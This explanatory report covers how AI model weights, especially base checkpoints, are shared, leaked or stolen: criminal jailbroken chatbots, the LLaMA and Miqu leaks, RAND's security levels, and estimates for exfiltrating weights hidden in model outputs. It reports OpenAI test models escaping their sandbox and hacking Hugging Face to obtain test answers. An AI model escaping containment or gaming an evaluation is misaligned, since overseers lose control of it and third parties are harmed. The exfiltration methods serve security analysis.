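By the summer of 2026, Tinker had dropped all seven base models on the April list. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* gives their retirement date as 12 June and recommends replacing them with newer Qwen base models with 9 or 35 billion parameters. The suggested replacement for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is about one-nineteenth its size.

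Thinking Machines retires models for several reasons, including low use and the arrival of better ones, but does not say why it retired each one. Small modern models can also outperform older, larger ones. Still, if many customers had been paying to train a very large base model, the company would probably have replaced it with another large one. In April, DeepSeek had published a base model more than twice as large.

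Some companies also sell completions, where the customer sends text and the base model continues it. OpenAI has offered davinci-002 this way, and Hyperbolic, a company that rents out computing power, has sold completions from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Writers and researchers can use such a service without owning a server. Meta had already published the Llama weights, so of these two services, only OpenAI's gave access to a base model that people couldn't download.

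### Closed models on customers' own hardware

Developers sometimes place closed weights on machines outside their own data centres. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in a customer's building, including servers with no internet connection. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by US nuclear weapons laboratories.

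Governments can also get models with fewer restrictions. In June 2025, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies and said they refused less often when handling classified material. An intelligence analyst may need a summary of a bomb-making manual, which an ordinary model might decline to write.

But these are finished models, post-trained for the customer's needs. A government agency that wants fewer refusals still wants an assistant that follows instructions, and the developer can supply one directly. No public contract seems to give a government or company a closed developer's pre-RLHF checkpoint as a file. Secret contracts could exist, especially in defence.

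### Why hosting and transfer carry different risks

The main danger with hosted access is that a customer will misuse the model without the provider noticing. For example, a customer could train a Nova checkpoint to write fraudulent emails and use it until a classifier or a complaint exposed the scheme and AWS suspended the account.

Once a developer has given a customer the model file, it can sue if the customer breaks the contract but cannot take the model back. The developer also depends on the customer's security. If it gave its base model to 20 companies, an intruder would need to break into only one of them to steal it, and the developer might struggle to find out which.

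Hosted access carries risk because each system that loads the checkpoint for customers is another one the provider has to protect. Customers could also distill the model even if the contract forbids it, though distilling a base checkpoint would capture mostly style and knowledge.

The two arrangements can be similar in practice. When a developer installs a closed model in a customer's building, the customer has the weights on site, but its staff may have no ordinary way to copy them. The risk then depends on how well the hardware and encryption resist someone who has plenty of time alone with the machine.

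### What criminals buy

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024), an early study of the criminal market, examined 212 malicious applications of language models from 2023. Fourteen were services for sale on underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people share chatbots and prompts.

The researchers identified eight underlying models, none of which was a stolen checkpoint. Some were open models that someone had already tuned to answer freely. Others were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the sellers manipulated with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers collected 182 of these prompts.

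Most of the subscriptions cost between $10 and $200 a month. WormGPT, one of the most expensive, earned an estimated $28,000 in two months, which is a good income for one seller but far less than the cost of training a large model. The study covered only products that researchers could find and test, so it could have missed a private sale to a wealthy buyer.

WormGPT is the best-known criminal service linked to a base model. SlashNext, an email-security company, described it in July 2023. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters that EleutherAI released in 2021, and its seller claimed to have trained it further on material about malware. The seller apparently built the product from a model that was free to download. He or she closed the service that August after it attracted press attention.

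Other sellers kept using the name WormGPT. In June 2025 Cato Networks, a network-security company, examined two newer products sold under that name and found that one used Grok, xAI's commercial model, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The sellers had instructed each model to ignore its usual rules. In November 2025 Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access, and KawaiiGPT, a similar tool that anyone could download for free.

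Google's threat-intelligence team reported a similar case in February 2026. The seller of a hacking assistant called Xanthorox advertised it as a private, custom-built AI, but Google found that the tool relied on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini. The team also observed that criminals struggled to develop their own models and preferred established ones.

All these companies, including Google, sell defences and gain when customers worry about criminal AI, which is a good reason to be careful with their warnings about how dangerous a product is. Their findings about which models the products run on are more convincing, because they make the products look less impressive than advertised.

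Criminals also steal access to hosted models. In 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen passwords and keys to run commercial models on other people's accounts, apparently to sell the access. The buyer gets a strong finished model, and the victim pays for the computing. The provider can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but a replacement may cost very little. For ordinary fraud, stolen access is a much better bargain than a base model, which needs its own server and further training.

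### Whether stolen weights are for sale

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, says in a note that people trade stolen frontier weights on hidden forums. If this were true, a criminal without any hacking skill could buy a model that its developer had never released.

However, there seems to be no public record of such a sale that names the model, gives the price and includes evidence that someone checked the files. A forum advertisement would not be enough, because sellers of stolen data often exaggerate or invent what they have, and the criminal chatbots described above show how easily someone can rename an existing model. Weights from a few known leaks have circulated, but free of charge.

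Sales may have happened even though none has been documented. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably keep it, and a company that bought one would have reason to hide the purchase. But frequent sales on forums would be harder to hide, because sellers have to advertise and buyers complain when they feel cheated. Any real sales have probably been rare and private.

Weights are also hard to sell illegally. A buyer will want proof that the model is genuine, but a few good answers could secretly come from a commercial service. If the seller hands over the whole file as proof, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. After the first sale, the buyer can make perfect copies and undercut the seller, so the price could fall quickly unless both sides keep the file secret.

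### What a stolen base model would be worth

Free downloads limit the price of stolen weights. A sensible buyer would pay no more than the stolen model's extra value over the best free one, minus the cost of finishing its training and the risk of getting caught. That extra value is roughly zero if the stolen model is no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which anyone may download and use commercially.

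Amazon's tests of Ergo give a rough idea of how far free models lag behind closed ones. The company compared eight open-weight models with five closed ones on several kinds of work. The table shows the best score in each group:

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 78 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65 (Ergo) | 85 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
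| Terminal-Bench Science | 36 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 21 (Ergo) | 73 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

On one software test, the best free model has already caught up with the closed model, so a thief could hardly charge anything for the closed model's ability on that kind of work. On very long tasks, closed models are so far ahead that a criminal group or a rival company might pay a lot for one. Amazon had an interest in making its own open model look good, but that would tend to understate the gap.

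These scores were measured on models after post-training, which is a problem for anyone trying to sell a base version. A buyer of the Claude Fable 5.2 base checkpoint would have to do the post-training to get close to the finished model's score of 73 on the longest tasks.

Public models can reduce the work of post-training a base model. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of Inkling. But anyone who started from a free base model could do the same, so this method makes a stolen base model more valuable only if its pretraining was substantially better than that of the free ones.

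A stolen model also loses value quickly. Ergo, which is free to download, beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on both of Amazon's own tests in the table. On AI SWE it scored 65, against 55 for GPT-5.5 and 41 for Opus 4.8. A thief who had kept either model to sell later would now be competing with a free one that scores higher on these tests.

A stolen base model would be worth most to a buyer with the staff and chips to do serious post-training, and when the model was well ahead of any publicly available one. A competing AI company or a government could be such a buyer. It might save most of the cost of pretraining and learn something about how the model was designed. A legitimate company would find it hard to profit from the purchase, because a former employee could reveal it and a court might then block any product built on the model.

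A few buyers might want the weights for reasons other than the model's general ability. Tan and colleagues found that an attacker trying to get around the safeguards of one company's product could benefit from the base model underneath it. Someone planning a biological attack might want a model trained on material left out of filtered public models, and would care little about its resale value or coding ability.

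## Recorded leaks and thefts

Four sets of weights have reached the public without their developer's permission, if forum reports about one of them are right. Two were base models from Meta, which had already shared one with outside researchers and published the other a day after the reported leak. In the other known cases, people took documents, source code or access to a model, but apparently no weights. As of early December 2026, no developer, court or government seems to have confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed laboratory.

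### Weights that got out

| Case | What got out | Base model? | Who let it out | How far it spread | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Checkpoints of an image model, and source code | No | An unidentified intruder | At least 24 GitHub repositories linked to it | Sent copyright notices |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters | Yes | Someone who had obtained research access | Anyone could download it by torrent | Had at least one copy taken down, and kept sharing models with researchers |
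| Miqu, January 2024 | A compressed model with 70 billion parameters | Probably not | A customer's employee | Hugging Face and 4chan | Confirmed the leak and left the files up |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Reportedly the full weights | Reportedly yes | Unknown | By torrent, about a day before release | Published the model as planned |

An intruder took files from NovelAI, a paid service that generates stories and pictures, so the case was closer to theft than to a leak. A 2023 copy of Wikipedia's article on the service, hosted at iiab.live, dates the breach to 6 October 2022. NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, had made the image model by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

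Nearly eight weeks later, Anlatan was still trying to get copies removed. Its notice to GitHub (2022), a site where programmers share code, listed a repository with links to the leaked software and 23 copies that other users had made of that repository. Anlatan had caught the user who posted the repository distributing its model once before. The repository's name indicated a version for computers with little graphics memory, which suggests that people were running the model at home.

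Anlatan apparently also complained to Google. An anonymous Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes two notices from November 2022 about online notebooks that distributed the leaked checkpoints. Other users called the poster a spammer, but the thread links to the notices in a public archive.

### LLaMA and what people built on it

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central copy to remove.

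Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker, who used the name "llamanon", had left in the files a personal identifier meant for tracing leaks. Meta could perhaps have used it to find the application behind the leak, but there seems to be no public record that it named or sued anyone. A Meta spokesperson said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The leaker may therefore have been a genuine researcher or someone who got access under false pretences.

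Accounts of Meta's response differ. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the company had done nothing for several days and that the torrent still worked. But Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a GitHub notice telling a user that Meta had requested the removal of a copy. The user's repository was offline when Vice wrote about it. Both reports are probably accurate, since a company can ask GitHub to take down a page but has nobody to ask about a torrent. Meta also told reporters that it would keep sharing its research openly, according to Fortune (2023).

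Programmers quickly made the base model useful. On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, an assistant they had made from the same model for less than $600. They had trained it on 52,000 requests and answers generated with one of OpenAI's models. Vicuna, released at the end of the month, was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

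Within four weeks, people with small budgets had turned leaked base weights into passable assistants by training on a finished model's answers. This spared them most of the work of post-training. The episode is the best real example of how little protection a base model gets from lacking instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence about today's models, because nobody expected Alpaca to work alone for hours on a hard technical problem.

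It is also unclear how much of this depended on the leak. Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta meant to approve, so Alpaca would probably have existed without it. The leak mattered more to hobbyists, who had no university to apply from but could now run the model and improve the software around it.

Commentators worried most about misuse. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who wanted it. He had a point about the licence, which held back only law-abiding companies. But anyone could download the torrent, and its most visible users seem to have been curious hobbyists. One researcher posted examples of LLaMA imitating Star Trek characters.

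The fullest official complaint about the LLaMA leak is a letter that US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. They listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations as possible results. The actual cases they cited were much milder. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate chats with matches, and Stanford had taken its public Alpaca demonstration offline after it gave false and troubling answers.

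Three months after the LLaMA leak, the senators had good reason to cite any serious crime they knew it had enabled. Their examples of real criminal misuse involved other models: malware, phishing and fraud with ChatGPT, a closed model, and sexual images of real people with Stable Diffusion, an open one. This is some evidence that the leak caused no spectacular harm in its first months, but it is poor evidence about small harms. A victim of a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and someone running LLaMA at home left no logs for an investigator to find.

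The letter also compares how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded when asked to write a note impersonating someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison makes LLaMA look more compliant than it generally was, since the smallest version refused about half of the harmful instructions in later tests by Kissane and colleagues. But a fraudster can try several times and needs only one attempt to succeed.

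The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. These questions mattered because each recipient might pass the file on. They became less pressing in July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, including for most commercial uses. After that, a criminal who wanted a Meta model did not need the leaked one, and it is hard to separate the leak's later effects from those of ordinary publication.

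### Miqu and Llama 3.1

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people guessed that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it did. VentureBeat reported that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

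According to Mensch, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's public model, so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, with each weight stored at lower precision to save memory. The Hugging Face page gave Mistral's usual prompt format, which a model normally learns in instruction tuning, so Miqu was probably a finished assistant.

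Another user soon posted an "unquantized" version. Converting the file to a larger format makes the model easier to train further, but it can't restore the precision lost in compression. If Mistral gave customers only compressed copies, the leak didn't expose the full-precision weights.

Mensch left a joking comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand that anyone remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to take the model down. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old by then, the company had better ones, and it had built the model on weights that were already public. A company that lost its newest model, with every later product depending on it, would be unlikely to respond so lightly.

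The evidence for a leak of Llama 3.1 405B is weaker. In July 2024, about a day before Meta released the model on the 23rd, users of 4chan and other forums reported a torrent that appeared to contain the base version. At two bytes per parameter, the files would have taken up about 810 gigabytes, so few people could have finished downloading them, let alone run the model, before the official release. There seems to be no confirmed account of who posted the torrent. Meta released both the base and the finished version, so anyone with a leaked copy had access at most a day early.

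Before these leaks, Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers, Mistral had shared Miqu with customers, and Meta was about to release Llama 3.1 to everyone. Leaks like these show the risk of sharing files with many outsiders. They are much weaker evidence about the risk to a checkpoint that never leaves a company's own machines.

### Cases in which nobody is known to have taken weights

| Case | What got out | Base model? | Who let it out | How far it spread | What the company did |
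|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | No model | An engineer, Linwei Ding | His own cloud account and computer | Detected and reported the copying, and testified |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | No model | Anthropic, by accident | Thousands of copies on GitHub | Sent copyright requests |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos | No; use of a finished model | A contractor's worker | A small private chat group | Opened an investigation |
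| OpenAI, April 2026 | Use of unreleased models | Unclear; use only | OpenAI, by accident | Some paying customers, briefly | The models soon disappeared from the menu |
| Mistral, May 2026 | About 450 code repositories | None reported | A hacking group | The group offered them for sale | Confirmed an intrusion but said core systems were safe |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal datasets and credentials | None reported | OpenAI's models, during a test | OpenAI's test systems | Closed the holes and replaced credentials |

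No one has shown that Linwei Ding copied a model from Google, although newspapers often describe him as the man who stole its AI. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the jury found he took: details of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on ordinary graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A competitor could use these to try to build better machines for training models, but it would still have to train a model.

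Ding uploaded the documents to a personal account from about May 2022 to April 2023. While still at Google, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese company and setting up another. He told potential investors that he could base an AI supercomputer on Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. Prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that his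 links were to Chinese companies, which the law does not treat as the Chinese state.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Amy Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

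In the spring of 2026, Anthropic left details of Mythos, an unannounced model, in a database that anyone could open. Days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Patricia Miller (2026) reported in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on an investors' site, that the files were public for about three hours and contained more than 500,000 lines.

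Claude Code is the program around the model and contains no weights. A security expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought the leaked code might still help a skilled attacker by revealing how Anthropic's internal systems work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. By then, one programmer had used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept it available. Nobody can rewrite weights in the same way, but the speed of the copying gives a fair idea of how quickly a small model would spread if its weights leaked.

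In April a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws, and had limited it to about 40 companies. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's past habits, which it knew from information hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

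The group could send requests to Mythos, as a customer could, but it did not have the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. David Lindner, a security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. That is a reasonable guess about access to the model, since a spy agency has far more patience and skill than a chat group. But he offered no evidence for it, and getting the weights would be a different and much harder job.

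OpenAI had a smaller lapse the same month. According to Patricia Miller, the model menu in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, briefly offered some paying customers GPT-5.5 before its release, along with other models under code names. Several were labeled "glacier-alpha", and she describes these as checkpoints. A few developers tried GPT-5.5 before the options disappeared. Nothing suggests that any of the models was a base model, and no files left OpenAI's machines.

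In May, a group called TeamPCP broke into Mistral and took about 450 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group asked roughly $25,000 for them and threatened to give them away if nobody paid. The repositories reportedly included code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models. Such code could be very useful for post-training a base checkpoint stolen from the same company.

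The stolen data came to only about 5 gigabytes, which is a good reason to doubt that it included any important weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, 5 gigabytes could hold a model of at most 10 billion parameters, while Mistral's largest public base model has 675 billion. Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with some of its software packages but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Pixelmind AI, an unsigned news digest, says that the same campaign reached two computers belonging to OpenAI employees.

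### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, could hack. It had reduced their refusals on hacking and left off its usual filters to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models broke out of the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers.

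Nobody has reported that any weights moved in either direction. The incident is relevant because internal models with fewer refusals can be dangerous while the developer still has them. Outsiders hear less about these checkpoints than about any others except base models, and they are more useful to a thief than base models because they follow instructions. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype. After the incident, it deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access, precautions it could have taken with any idle checkpoint.

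Hugging Face noticed the intruder before it knew whose it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wondered whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, but it was neither. Co-founder Clement Delangue said the skill of the attack had made the company suspect a leading laboratory (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

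Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that anyone had changed the public models. An intruder who secretly altered a popular set of weights there would affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards, even without stealing anything.

Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Restrictions on weights would have to take into account that defenders benefit from models they can run privately.

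### Why the September advisory was about distillation

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't require stealing its weights.

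Distillation trains one model on another's answers, as Stanford researchers did on a small scale to make Alpaca. Whoever does this doesn't get the original weights and has to supply their own base model.

Someone who trains a model on another model's answers gets an imitation of the finished assistant, including the reasoning and style that post-training added. They don't get the developer's early checkpoints, because customers can normally query only the finished release. They also don't get everything the original model knows, because their model learns only from answers to the questions they asked.

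The defences also differ, because encrypting a weights file does not stop someone from asking the model questions. A developer has to look for accounts with suspicious patterns of use, but this may fail. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that companies can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. The developer then sees only ordinary customers and has no part in the later sale.

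Martindale reports that distillation still worries US companies and officials because foreign rivals can use it to train cheaper and faster models. But the advisory is of almost no use for estimating the risk to base weights. At most, it is weak evidence that the agencies had no weight theft they were ready to announce, and they might well have kept quiet about one.

### What known cases cannot show

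We know about these cases because somebody made them public. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them for strangers to download. TeamPCP advertised what it had taken because it wanted a buyer. Anthropic said in its statement on Mythos that it was investigating "a report", which might mean it first heard of the intruders from journalists. By then, the intruders had been using the model for as long as it had been public.

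An intelligence service that copied a base checkpoint would tell nobody, run the model on its own machines, and avoid releasing any product that could reveal the theft. The developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would be missing. If it did notice the copying, it might prefer not to tell its investors and customers.

Ding's case gives some idea of how slow discovery can be, since almost two years passed between his first uploads and his indictment. Yet the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding also used an account in his own name on his employer's cloud service. A more careful insider might have gone undiscovered for longer, or permanently.

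Model weights are far larger than a few thousand pages of text, so copying them may be easier to detect. That is a reason to think theft is difficult, but it is based on how computer networks work rather than on known cases. We can't calculate a rate of theft from those cases because nobody knows how many attempts there have been or what share of successful thefts were discovered. No theft of frontier weights is on record, which is what we would expect if nobody had stolen any, but also if a few very capable governments had.

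Watermarks and identifiers might let Meta or Mistral trace a file that someone posted in public, but developers can't check files they never see.

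## How weights could be stolen, and how hard it would be

Few cases are public, so most of what outsiders know about stealing a leading model's weights comes from security experts' judgement and engineering calculations. Nobody has been able to check either against a confirmed theft of such weights.

The fullest account is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND listed a method of attack if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

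The list has 38 methods in nine categories:

| Category | Methods | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known and undiscovered software flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen, guessed or exposed passwords and keys |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes and poorly guarded extra copies |
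| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, and reaching isolated machines |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from an unlocked room to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers, equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and planted employees |

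Money spent defending against one category of attack does little to prevent the others. A company with excellent encryption could still lose its weights if someone bribed or blackmailed one of its engineers.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely different kinds of attacker were to succeed with each method. RAND asked them to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores don't measure the odds of stealing a model from OpenAI or Google. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND suspects that such assessments underestimate the threat from states, because several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

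The scores are also more than two years old. If criminals get models as good at hacking as the ones that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026, some criminals could probably carry out attacks that the experts thought only a government could.

### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attack. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

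| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Ordinary commercial security products, access controls, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central storage, approval by more than one person, tools for using weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
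| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states (OC5) | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The same government can fall into two classes, because OC4 covers operations that a leading state could run more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few it cares about most. A developer's risk therefore depends partly on how much a state wants its model.

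SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Such a company would have few defences designed to stop an employee like Linwei Ding.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

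There seems to be no public independent audit that places a named developer on this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to know-how, such as training methods, and says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. That is a cautious guess about know-how rather than weights, although the paper's levels also assume that the weights are suitably protected. Developers have made security promises, but outsiders can rarely test them.

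### How a base checkpoint differs from the deployed model

RAND does not give base checkpoints a level of their own. It does mention checkpoints left over from training as an example of extra copies that a company may keep by accident, without anyone knowing they exist. Most of the comparison below is inference from how developers train and serve models:

| | Deployed model | Base checkpoint | Basis for the comparison |
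|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | One or more on every group of machines that answers requests | Probably few of the final version, but perhaps many from earlier in training | Inference, partly from open projects that saved over 100 checkpoints |
| People with access | Most staff and all customers can use it without touching the file | Fewer people use it, but researchers may need the file itself | Inference |
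| Storage | Machines that must stay reachable from the internet | Training machines, archives and backups | RAND for the deployed model, inference for the base |
| Monitoring | Probably constant, since faults affect customers | Possibly weak for old copies | RAND on forgotten copies, otherwise inference |

A base checkpoint is easier to protect than a deployed model, mainly because customers don't need it. RAND thought that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A deployed model has to be connected in some way, but a developer could encrypt a base checkpoint and store it on a machine with no network connection.

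Pre-alignment weights are much harder to protect while post-training is under way. Researchers may start dozens of experiments from the same base model, and some training methods need a frozen copy loaded throughout. The developer may also return to the checkpoint months later to make a new version. At those times the checkpoint could be more exposed than the deployed model, because the people working with it need more access than customers, who can only send requests. Afterwards, its security depends largely on whether someone remembers to restrict access to it and delete the spare copies.

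### How long a copy takes

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which is public, takes up 1.6 terabytes, or 12.8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second would transfer a model of that size in about 3.6 hours. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machine, the transfer would take 160 days.

Security staff have many more chances to notice a theft that takes five months than one that takes an afternoon. RAND's experts still argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

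For a model that answers customers, the developer cannot set the limit anywhere near zero. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an intruder who already controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that he or she also controls. They estimate the number of days, T, and the chance of finishing undetected as

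$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}, \qquad P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, s is the share of that data which can carry hidden content, and p is the chance of detection on any one day.

One estimate assumes a 3.6-terabyte model, up to 200,000 accounts receiving its output, up to one-tenth of that output carrying hidden data, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the maximum number of accounts and share of hidden data, and ten pages of text per account each day, the theft would take 6,000 days and have about a 0.2% chance of success. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. If each account also received one picture a day, stealing even the uncompressed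 model would take only 118 days, because pictures contain much more data than text.

The success rates depend on the 0.1% daily chance of detection, which is a guess. If that chance were 2%, the 188-day theft would succeed about 2% of the time. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula ignores the added risk when an intruder is more active.

An attacker could steal a base checkpoint this way only if it was on a machine that answers outsiders' queries, as it might be if the developer sold access to it. No customers use an archived checkpoint, so the developer could set a far lower limit on outgoing data. The limit would have to apply at the edge of the company's network, because training machines regularly send each other terabytes when they save checkpoints.

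### Shrinking the weights first

Compression is the part of the formula that a thief can most easily change. People who run models usually compress them by a factor of four at most, because the compressed model has to work quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues conclude that this makes compression of 16 to 100 times possible "with minimal trade-offs". In the example above, that would cut 160 days to between 1.6 and 10 days.

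Their measurements support the lower figure much better than the higher one. They compressed two small models from Alibaba, retrained them, and tested them on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. They also measured the prediction loss on web text, where lower is better:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% | 3.28 |
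| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 3.16 |
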